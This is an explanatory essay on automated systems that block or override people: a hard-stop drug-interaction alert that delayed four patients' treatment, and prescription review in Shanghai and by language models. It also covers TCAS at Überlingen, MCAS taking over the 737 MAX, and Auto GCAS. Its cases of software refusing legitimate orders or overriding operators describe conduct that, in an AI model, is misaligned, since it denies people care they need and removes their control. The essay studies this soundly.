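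One of the drugs was warfarin, which slows clotting to protect patients at risk of dangerous clots. The other was an antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Malone, Horn and colleagues, in *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim*, describe several ways the antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect. It slows the breakdown of warfarin, pushes it off the blood proteins that bind it, and disturbs the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting. The patient may then bleed. If no other antibiotic is suitable, doctors can reduce the danger by testing the blood more often and adjusting the warfarin dose.

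The ordering software had the patient's current prescriptions and a rule against combining the two drugs. It had no information on how badly the patient needed the antibiotic or whether the ward was already testing the patient's blood every day. The doctor could know both, but might have missed the warfarin on the chart or forgotten the interaction. Nearly all the prescribers in the trial were resident doctors, who are still in training.

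### A block with two ways round it

Before the trial, a pharmacist phoned any prescriber who ordered both warfarin and the antibiotic TMP/Sulfa. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners either to keep getting these calls or to get a pop-up that blocked the order. Strom and Schinnar (2011) quote the pop-up in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*. The combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need for the TMP/Sulfa". Prescribers ordering warfarin had to stop the antibiotic first, and those whose patients urgently needed the antibiotic had to phone the pharmacy. The only other way to get past the pop-up was to enter that the antibiotic was for preventing one type of pneumonia, which prescribers did for only seven alerts.

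This was a refusal rather than an override, because the doctor could still get the drug through a pharmacist. But the researchers had made that route "deliberately inconvenient", in the words of Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals.

The university's ethics board at first doubted that the trial was ethical, because it was sure the block would work and worried about the patients whose doctors would not get it. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check every month for patients who had missed a drug they needed.

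HealthExec's *AIM Feature* gives the detailed counts. The control group saw no pop-up, so its 148 cases are times when one would have appeared.

| | Blocking alert | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Warfarin reordered | 78 | 121 |
| Antibiotic reordered | 5 | 2 |
| Both reordered | 0 | 5 |

The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference. If a pharmacist phoned after 15 minutes and persuaded the doctor to drop the combination, the control group's figure would not have included that change. The block's effect also weakened after the first three months, though the groups still differed at the end.

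### Four patients who waited

The monthly checks found four patients whose treatment the alert had probably or certainly disrupted. One got the antibiotic three days late. Doctors failed to prescribe it to a second patient, who was critically ill and should have had it to prevent an infection. The other two got warfarin one day and three days late. Infectious-disease specialists had recommended the antibiotic for the first patient, according to a doctor's blog post, *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (doctorrw, 2010).

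The ethics board then stopped the trial a few weeks before its planned end. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Strom nevertheless said the block "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* The records support the weaker claim that the block put four people at risk.

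In International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, Strom says the doctors probably got distracted and never phoned the pharmacy. If so, nobody weighed the software's evidence against the doctor's and decided that the patient should wait. When a system refuses an order and a busy person has to follow up, the effect can be the same as overriding that person. The wording may have contributed, since it made an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic but not for those who urgently needed warfarin.

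Afterwards the hospitals went back to relying on phone calls. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, and that this was sometimes justified, for example in patients with HIV.

### Bleeds that nobody counted

The trial cannot show whether the software or the doctors were right more often. The registered outcomes, which MedPath reproduces, were joint orders, accidental stopping of warfarin and delays to the antibiotic, but not bleeding. The main measure was whether the doctor dropped the order, rightly or wrongly, so the trial would count a dropped order as a success even if the patient needed the antibiotic and got it three days late.

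If the doctors who met the block had behaved like the control group, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders. They dropped 111, so the block stopped about 85 more. It also disrupted four treatments, or about one for every 21 extra orders stopped. Assuming a disrupted treatment is as bad as a serious bleed, the block did more good than harm only if more than about one in 21 of those 85 orders would have led to a serious bleed.

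Even that may make the block look better than it was, because the 194 alerts involved only 52 patients. If the block worked equally well for all of them, it kept about 23 patients from getting the combination, and the break-even rate rises to about one serious bleed for every six patients. Strom and Schinnar write that finding the real rate would require further review of the records of patients who received both drugs.

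The threshold for refusing an order also depends on how bad a delay is compared with a bleed. In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston argued that the patients who went without the antibiotic ran a greater risk from the delay than from the combination, because no other drug is as good for some serious infections. His judgement doesn't cover the patients whose doctors dropped an order. The ethics board also had difficulty weighing the two harms, because a monthly check can find a patient who waited three days for an antibiotic but cannot identify one who would have bled without the block.

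Strom would keep hard stops for orders such as prescribing a pregnant woman isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. Almost nothing a doctor could know about the patient would make that order right, so blocking it ignores little useful information. Whether to prescribe warfarin and the antibiotic together, however, depends on the patient.

### Asking for a reason instead

The same group tested a milder response at two of the university's hospitals. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two warnings about combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group saw an ordinary message box. The other had to enter a "reason for override", according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized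 Alert*.

Doctors dropped the drug after 114 of the 464 alerts that required a reason (25%) and after 154 of the 560 ordinary ones (28%). Requiring a reason made no measurable difference. The two trials involved different drugs and different control groups, so the gap between 57% and 25% doesn't cleanly measure the effect of blocking. But the second trial suggests that making doctors type something is not enough to make them reconsider. The alert only required an answer, whereas the robot at the chemical plant's valve used the operator's answer to revise its estimate of the danger.

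### Why doctors dismiss most warnings

Strom called the interaction between warfarin and this antibiotic one of the "very, very few" drug interactions that have been shown to matter. Ordering systems warn about many others, and doctors who see warnings all day stop reading them, which is called *alert fatigue*. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a hospital data set of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any. Clinicians dismissed 98.9% of them. Many concerned itching, a rash or nausea, but clinicians also dismissed 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions.

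Dismissing a typical warning can be reasonable. Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, studied 1,144 patients on opioids at five Australian hospitals, some of which introduced pop-up alerts. Almost three quarters of the patients had at least one potential drug interaction, but only 0.6% of these interactions caused harm. If a warning appeared for every potential interaction and the doctor knew nothing else, dropping the drug would be right only if the harm were more than about 165 times as bad as going without the drug.

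The alerts reduced potential interactions, but not those that pharmacists judged clinically relevant. They did not measurably reduce harm either, but only eleven patients were harmed, so the study had little chance of detecting a change.

These habits weaken the case for just warning the human. Asking the operator to confirm worked in the valve example because the operator, once warned, dropped most of the bad orders. If the operator confirmed 99% of good orders and 99% of bad ones, the answer would not help the robot tell them apart, and the worker near the valve would be no safer.

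Warnings can still work. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which found that alerts improved prescribing. Only ten or eleven (the review gives both numbers) measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the 69 did not meet the review's quality criteria.

### Three levels of warning in Shanghai

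*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Huang, 2026) compares warnings and blocks on a much larger scale, using 2.56 million prescriptions from 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. Rule-based software flagged almost 5% of them as wrong and assigned each to one of three levels.

| Level | What the doctor has to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
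|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason for keeping it | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

Asking for a reason seems to have worked far better here than in Philadelphia, possibly because many of the warnings were about a wrong dose or quantity, which a doctor can correct without giving up the treatment. One nasal spray accounted for 15,113 of the 40,877 prescriptions the system stopped. The ordering software filled in the adult dose of two sprays per nostril, and doctors often left it unchanged for children, who should get one. Those doctors had no private information that favoured the higher dose.

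In the first months of 2024, the checking software missed almost all of these overdoses, flagging two to four prescriptions a month. It treated the "2" as the total for both nostrils, which would have been correct for a child. In April, pharmacists traced the mismatch and changed the rule, and in May the software flagged 3,022 prescriptions.

Doctors went ahead with 98.3% of the prescriptions that the software flagged as unsuited to the patient's condition. The hospital had set most of these flags to the reminder level, which makes sense if the doctor usually has more information than the software about why the patient needs the drug. Huang had no data on patients' health and no independent check of the flags, so we don't know whether the doctors were right. The 96.91% figure for the mandatory level measures only how often the block worked, and some of the blocked prescriptions may have been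 sound.

The Shanghai system also differs in what happens when nobody responds. When a doctor gives a reason for keeping a prescription after a warning, a pharmacist who is online can object, but if the pharmacist doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the prescription goes ahead. In Philadelphia, when nobody made the call, the patient went without the drug. Letting the order through by default avoids that kind of delay, but also lets through mistaken orders that no pharmacist had time to read. If the pharmacist does object, the doctor at this level can still insist by recording a reason.

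### Language models that check prescriptions

The Philadelphia alert worked from a list of drugs. If the specialists' advice to give the antibiotic was in the patient's notes, a language model could have read it and taken it into account.

*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of checking on 40 written patient cases containing 91 prescribing errors. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model whose scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Pharmacists alone identified 46% of the errors and pharmacists with the model's help 61%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone found 52%, and the model and a pharmacist together found 66%.

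In an earlier round of the same study, only about a third of the problems the model flagged were real by the researchers' standard. A hospital that forwarded every flag to its doctors would risk more alert fatigue. Having a pharmacist read the flags first, as Ong and colleagues propose, would spare doctors many false alarms.

With the model's help, the pharmacists' accuracy on one kind of error, wrong dosing, fell from 52% to 43%. Ong and colleagues compare this with evidence that inaccurate AI predictions make radiologists perform worse. Some pharmacists may have given up a correct judgement because the model's output contradicted it, which is the opposite mistake to dismissing an alert without reading it.

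*Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) compared five models on 100 prescriptions from the question bank of a Chinese pharmacists' competition, using the official answers as the standard. Tests on written cases can measure how well a model uses the information it is given, but they leave out whatever a doctor has noticed at the bedside and not yet written down, which may explain an order that looks wrong.

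## The Überlingen collision: a cockpit warning against a controller's order

Pilots on a collision course have little time to resolve conflicting instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller ordered a Russian airliner over southern Germany to descend, and seven seconds later a warning system in its cockpit instructed the crew to climb. The crew kept descending and hit a cargo aircraft whose pilots were following their own warning system's instruction to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

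The warning system, called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), cannot move the controls, unlike some flight software. The pilots therefore had to choose between its instruction and the controller's order.

### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers incoming signals with the aircraft's identity and altitude. According to the German accident investigators' final report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), TCAS sends out signals, calculates another aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply, and finds its direction with a directional antenna. Every second, it recalculates the time until the two aircraft will be closest. It needs no equipment on the ground.

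Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a *traffic advisory* if another aircraft is on a conflicting path and less than 48 seconds from closest approach. The crew hears "Traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft, but not manoeuvre yet. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft would still pass too close, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend, usually at 1,500 feet per minute. Its calculations assume that the pilots respond within five seconds.

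If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "Climb, climb" and the other "Descend, descend". Near Überlingen, the cargo aircraft was flying about 50 feet lower than the airliner, so its crew got the instruction to descend. That way, neither aircraft would have to cross the other's altitude.

### Fifty seconds near Lake Constance

The airliner, a Tupolev Tu-154M, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. The cargo aircraft, a Boeing 757, carried only its two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for them. In the Tupolev, the commander was flying under the supervision of an instructor, who was the pilot in command. A copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them.

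| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews hear "Traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller starts ordering the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | As the order ends, TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tupolev's copilot objects: "It says 'climb'." The instructor replies: "He is guiding us down" |
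| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the order, and the instructor then acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:13 | 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the traffic is ahead to their right; it is ahead to their left |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot points this out |
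| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had already started descending when TCAS instructed them to climb. The copilot asked "Descend?", but the controller's second order cut the discussion short, and nobody in the cockpit mentioned that TCAS might have priority. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller's order had not come first.

### Who knew what

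The controller could see both aircraft on radar but did not know that TCAS had given either crew an instruction, because the system sent nothing to the ground. His radar refreshed every 12 seconds, and the Boeing's descent did not show up until eight seconds before the collision. By then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought the problem was solved, and turned to another screen to deal with a delayed Airbus on a different frequency.

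The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe got such an alert but could not reach him by phone. He would have had to give his order at least a minute earlier to keep the aircraft properly separated. Johnson's (2004) *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, written for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, criticised BFU for saying little about how to assess the risks of such maintenance beforehand.

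The Tupolev's crew had both instructions but could not tell which source was better informed. TCAS detects only aircraft with working transponders, so for all they knew, the controller was steering them clear of an aircraft their display did not show. His mistake about the direction could have suggested the same thing. They could see the Boeing's lights, but in the dark, with the two aircraft closing at about 365 metres per second, they could not judge its height or path by eye.

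They could have inferred that the other aircraft, if it had TCAS, had an instruction to descend, because TCAS normally pairs a climb for one aircraft with a descent for the other. The BFU suggests that the instructor may not have known about this pairing, or may have doubted that TCAS entitled him to depart from a controller's order.

TCAS had no information about that order. It could detect that the Tupolev was descending, and the version on board could reverse its instructions if a crew flew the wrong way. But among other conditions, the aircraft that would now be told to climb had to be more than 100 feet above the other already. The two aircraft were descending almost level with each other, so TCAS did not reverse them. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, reports that a 2008 version allows reversals in more cases of this kind.

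### Two meanings of "backup"

The instructor's choice had some support in the documents his crew had trained on. The Tupolev's manual described following controllers' instructions correctly, together with looking out, as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Another passage suggested that TCAS would help if the crew lost contact with controllers. According to Flight International, Russian regulations at the time also put controllers' instructions first. But the manual prohibited any manoeuvre against a resolution advisory.

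The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. That can mean a system to use when no controller is available, or a last defence when the controller's measures have failed. A pilot who reads it the first way will obey a controller who is still giving orders. The guide also told pilots to follow a resolution advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance, unless they invoked emergency authority.

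The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had not settled the matter either. Its procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority", but under a technical annex they were not to manoeuvre against an advisory. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* reports that an ICAO spokesman said soon after the accident that no international standard covered a conflict between TCAS and a controller. ICAO's proposed training objectives did cover such a conflict, and advised pilots to follow TCAS.

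The Boeing's pilots had trained on clearer American guidance and had practised resolution advisories in a simulator, though not with a controller contradicting them. The Tupolev's crew had no simulator practice with TCAS. The FAA summarises the accident as two crews each following the procedures they had learned. This is a little generous to the Tupolev's crew, because their manual forbade what they did, but they would have had to find that rule among several that supported the opposite action.

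### A warning from Japan

A similar contradiction between a controller's order and a cockpit warning had nearly caused two Japan Air Lines aircraft to collide on 31 January 2001. A controller in Tokyo, responding to a conflict alert, confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747, instead of a DC-10, to descend. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

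The crews could see each other, and the 747 dived under the DC-10 just before their paths crossed. The dive seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators drafted recommendations to ICAO stressing that pilots should always comply with a resolution advisory, but did not send them until a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whether a contrary order came before, during or after it. ICAO's Council adopted stronger rules in March 2003, which took effect on 27 November 2003. The instruction from TCAS now takes priority over the controller's.

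### Why the priority had to be settled in advance

In the valve example, the robot did best to report the gas and wait for the operator's answer, as long as the delay did little harm. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds from the instruction to climb until the collision, and they needed most of that time to gain height. The controller's first order took almost eight seconds to say. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their descent, partly because the frequency was busy. BFU concluded that checking with the controller after a resolution advisory would defeat the purpose of TCAS.

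Even with more time, neither crew could have known which manoeuvre was safe without knowing what the other would do. Two aircraft at the same height are safe if one climbs and the other descends, or if one moves far enough while the other stays level, but they are in danger if both make the same choice.

The controller's plan and the TCAS plan would each have worked if both crews had followed it, but the aircraft collided because each crew followed a different one. The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed at 36,000 feet. Since the Tupolev was at 34,890 feet when their paths crossed, the Boeing would have passed about 1,100 feet above it. In a statement published in the appendices to BFU's report, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, Switzerland cited a simulation in which the TCAS instructions also kept the aircraft safely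 apart.

Russia argued in the same appendices that the Boeing's pilots could have avoided the collision, because they were on the same frequency and could hear the controller tell the Tupolev to descend. BFU thinks the captain probably did not take this in, since his own TCAS instruction came during the last second of the controller's first order. His copilot was returning from the lavatory and had no headset on. Changing plan based on a guess about the other crew is also risky. If the Boeing's pilots had begun to climb because the Tupolev was descending, and the Tupolev's pilots had begun to climb because they finally trusted TCAS, both aircraft would again have been moving the same way.

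Letting crews use their own judgement makes it more likely that both aircraft will move in the same direction. Suppose crews who are free to choose follow TCAS 95% of the time and otherwise do the opposite (invented figures). Two such crews, deciding independently, would move in the same direction in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of encounters. If one crew always followed TCAS, this would fall to 5%, and if both did, it would fall to zero. The Boeing's crew did what the later rule requires and still died, because the rule protects a crew only if the other crew follows it too.

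A rule that crews must always obey the controller would also be predictable, but it would work less well. TCAS issues a resolution advisory only when normal separation has already broken down, so a controller who contradicts it has probably missed something. The controller's order is like one from the plant operator who cannot see the gas leak, which gives the robot little evidence about whether the leak is dangerous. TCAS also instructs both crews at once, while the controller in Zurich gave an order to only one.

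The rule will sometimes be wrong, for instance if the controller knows about an aircraft without a transponder. BFU accepted that pilots should in principle make the final decision, but said that in this situation a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

### What the pilot may still decide

A pilot should not follow a resolution advisory into the ground or into a stall, and BFU gives warnings of terrain, stalls and wind shear priority over TCAS. Its recommendation to ICAO also made an exception for situations in which complying would be too dangerous. According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol took a similar view after the final report, ranking resolution advisories above everything except fundamentals such as collision with terrain. These exceptions cover hazards that TCAS is not designed to assess, and they do not include a controller's contrary order.

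American guidance from 2001 also allowed a crew to decline an advisory if they had definitely identified the other aircraft by sight and could keep clear of it. That exception would have been little use at Überlingen, because darkness made it impossible to judge this by sight. Under German guidance, pilots who decided not to follow an advisory were never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction, since the other aircraft might be moving that way.

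Pilots who follow TCAS against a controller's order are refusing that order. For a few seconds this overrides the controller, who has no other way to move the aircraft. Under ICAO's procedures, the crew deviates no more than necessary, tells the controller, and returns to the original clearance once the conflict is over. The crew can also switch TCAS off or limit it to traffic advisories. People therefore keep control throughout, although the controller temporarily loses their share of it.

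The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path during the manoeuvre, but he can follow this rule only if he knows the manoeuvre is happening. At Überlingen, he could have known only from a radio call, which he did not hear. The BFU recommended sending advisories to controllers' screens automatically, and Eurocontrol was still developing a way to do this when the report came out.

### Too low for an instruction

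Giving TCAS priority has no effect when it issues no instruction, as happened on 29 January 2025, when an American Airlines regional jet and an army helicopter collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The US accident investigators' report, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (NTSB, 2026), attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the army.

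The jet's TCAS issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact, but no resolution advisory. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that the system withholds resolution advisories below 900 feet in a descent and below 1,100 feet in a climb, so it worked as designed. The designers chose these limits to reduce nuisance alerts.

The system had therefore detected a threat but could not issue an instruction for avoiding it, and the jet's crew was not allowed to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The controller could have warned them about the helicopter, but NTSB (2026) found that he never did, and that they could not hear the helicopter's radio calls because it was on another frequency. The helicopter's crew believed they had the jet in sight. They also missed part of an instruction to pass behind it because another transmission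 blocked the radio, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

Investigators simulated the encounter with ACAS Xa, a successor to TCAS for airliners, which gave the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier. When they also lowered the limit for resolution advisories to 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with a version still in development cut the risk by more than half, even with the jet's limits unchanged.

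These figures measure the benefit in the circumstances of one accident. Whether to lower the limit for every airliner also depends on how often pilots would be told needlessly to climb while landing. If needless instructions were common, pilots might start to ignore TCAS, as doctors ignore most drug alerts, and the priority rule works only if both crews obey at once.

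## Flight software that takes over from the pilot: MCAS and Auto GCAS

TCAS can only instruct pilots, who still fly the plane. Other flight software moves the controls itself, even when the pilot is trying to do something else. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down on two flights that ended in crashes, killing 346 people. On fighter jets, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and it has saved more than a dozen pilots.

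### What MCAS was for

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wings stall and lose lift. The 737 MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tend to lift the nose more at high angles of attack. Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX handle like its predecessors at those angles (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

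MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or *trim*, its angle with thumb switches so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. With the autopilot off and the flaps up, MCAS responded to a high angle-of-attack reading by trimming the nose down for up to about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it by trimming the other way. But if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again, and nothing limited how far it could move the stabiliser in total.

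The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

### Two flights by the same Lion Air aircraft

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Bali fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. That evening a crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran from take-off until landing. He compared the displays with the standby instruments, concluded that his own display was wrong, and handed control to the first officer.

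Once the flaps were up, the aircraft kept trimming nose-down. The captain flipped the two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he later reconnected it, the problem returned, so he disconnected it again. For the rest of the flight the crew trimmed by hand, turning a wheel that moves the stabiliser through cables. They also had a third pilot in the cockpit to help.

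They only had to notice that the stabiliser was moving by itself and remember how to disconnect it, which they could do without knowing that MCAS existed. But the captain's logbook entry mentioned neither the stick shaker nor the cutout switches, so the next crew could not learn from it that using the switches had worked. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) found that the incomplete entry also helped leave the fault unrepaired.

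That crew took off the next morning as Lion Air flight 610, with 189 people on board. They had the same false stall warning and conflicting displays. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than twenty times while the first officer searched the handbook for the checklist on unreliable airspeed. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter and did not offset MCAS's nose-down trim. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea. Neither pilot used the cutout switches. According to Euronews (2019), nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to this malfunction.

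Each of the captain's corrections was evidence that the sensor was wrong, but MCAS did not use it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a high reading is genuine 99 times in 100, and pilots trim against a nose-down movement 5% of the time when the movement is needed and 95% of the time when it isn't. The probability that the reading is genuine is then still 84% after one correction, but 22% after two and about 1% after three.

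This treats the corrections as independent, although a confused crew may repeat the same mistake. In 2009, a pilot of Air France flight 447 kept pulling the nose up during a real stall until the aircraft hit the Atlantic. So software should not give way to every pilot who pulls up, but repeated corrections would have been a good reason to check the other sensor.

### Six minutes from Addis Ababa

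After the Lion Air crash, regulators ordered airlines to give 737 MAX pilots Boeing's instructions for stopping unwanted trim, but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. The flight left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The times below come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The stabiliser was at 5.6 units for take-off, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

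| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left sensor's reading starts to go wrong and soon reaches 74.5°, while the right one shows about 15°. The captain's stick shaker starts | 5.6 |
| 05:39:23 | The autopilot engages at the third attempt, then drops out after about half a minute | 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS trims the nose down for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims up for two seconds | 2.3 |
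| 05:40:22 | MCAS activates again, and the captain trims back for nine seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | At the first officer's suggestion, the crew uses the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, but the stabiliser does not move | 2.3 |
| 05:41:21 | The aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed of 340 knots | 2.3 |
| 05:41:56 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it is not working | 2.3 |
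| 05:43:11 | With the electric motor reconnected, the crew trims up twice, very briefly | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS activates for about five seconds | 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recording ends, with the nose more than 40° down | |

The first officer, who had flown for 361 hours, named the right switches less than 40 seconds after MCAS first activated. At the time, the captain's stick shaker was rattling, the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds, and a ground proximity warning had just ended.

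### Stopping the software without undoing what it did

The cutout switches stopped the third MCAS command from moving the stabiliser. But the stabiliser was still at 2.3 units, well below the neutral position of 4, and the pilots had to pull on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms) to hold the nose up. The switches had also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so the only way to move the stabiliser was with the hand wheel.

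The wheel gets harder to turn as an aircraft speeds up, especially while the pilots are pulling on the column. The engines were still close to take-off power, and the aircraft was flying faster than its limit. Pulling less hard would have made the wheel easier to turn but let the nose drop. The crew could therefore stop MCAS but not undo what it had already done. When they reconnected the motor, both their thumb switches and MCAS worked again.

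Investigators disagree about how much the crew was at fault. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian finding that MCAS caused the crash by repeatedly pushing the nose down in response to the false sensor reading. The American NTSB thought the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* reports that the NTSB wanted the cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and engine power. The NTSB also objected to a finding about missing MCAS documentation, because Boeing had sent the information to every operator of the aircraft four months before the crash.

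The American argument has some merit. Boeing's instructions mentioned that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the load on the column before disconnecting the motor. At the normal trim rate, holding the thumb switch for roughly another 12 seconds would have returned the stabiliser to 4.6 units. This shows that a crew could have recovered, but not that a designer could rely on crews to do so. Boeing had assumed during certification that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS activation within seconds, but two of the three crews that faced one in service crashed.

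### Changes before the MAX flew again

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing lists three changes to MCAS:

- It activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
- It activates only once in response to a false reading.
- It can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot overcome it with the control column.

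In the revised version the FAA approved, MCAS stays off if the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On flight 302 they differed by as much as 59 degrees, so the new software would not have acted. Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, but a disagreement is reason enough for the software to leave the flying to the crew, who have other instruments.

Suppose a sensor reads falsely high on one flight in 100,000 (an invented figure), so software that relies on it gets false data at the same rate. If the software instead requires two sensors to agree, and they fail independently, the rate falls to one flight in 10 billion. MCAS would then be unavailable on about two flights in 100,000, but this matters little because pilots hardly ever need it.

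Both sensors could give the same false reading if ice blocked them or a workshop miscalibrated them in the same way. The other two changes help in that case, because MCAS would act only once and the pilots could still hold the nose up. Boeing also revised the manuals and training, so pilots now learn about the system before they need to stop it.

### A fighter jet with an unconscious pilot

Auto GCAS also acts against the pilot's inputs, or when there are none. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article on a US Air Force site, describes a student whose F-16 was turning at more than eight times the force of gravity (8 g). Blood drained from his brain and he passed out. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor called "Two recover" over the radio. With less than four seconds left before impact, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it into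 a 5-g climb.

A warning could not have helped the student. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that blackouts of this kind last 12 seconds on average, followed by another 15 seconds of recovery. A disoriented pilot is awake but may believe that the aircraft is level when it is diving upside down. In both cases, the software has vital information that the pilot lacks.

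The software continuously predicts the jet's path from its position, movement and capabilities, and compares that path with a stored map of ground elevations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Auto GCAS works from the time left before impact rather than from a fixed altitude. A jet in a steep, fast dive needs far more height to recover than one in a shallow descent, so an altitude that leaves ample room in a shallow descent may be too low in a dive.

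If the system predicts a crash, it first prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and hands back control once the jet is on a safe path. The pilot can stop the manoeuvre by holding down a paddle switch on the control stick, or add to it. In one recovery that Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes, a student pilot regained consciousness during the climb and pulled harder.

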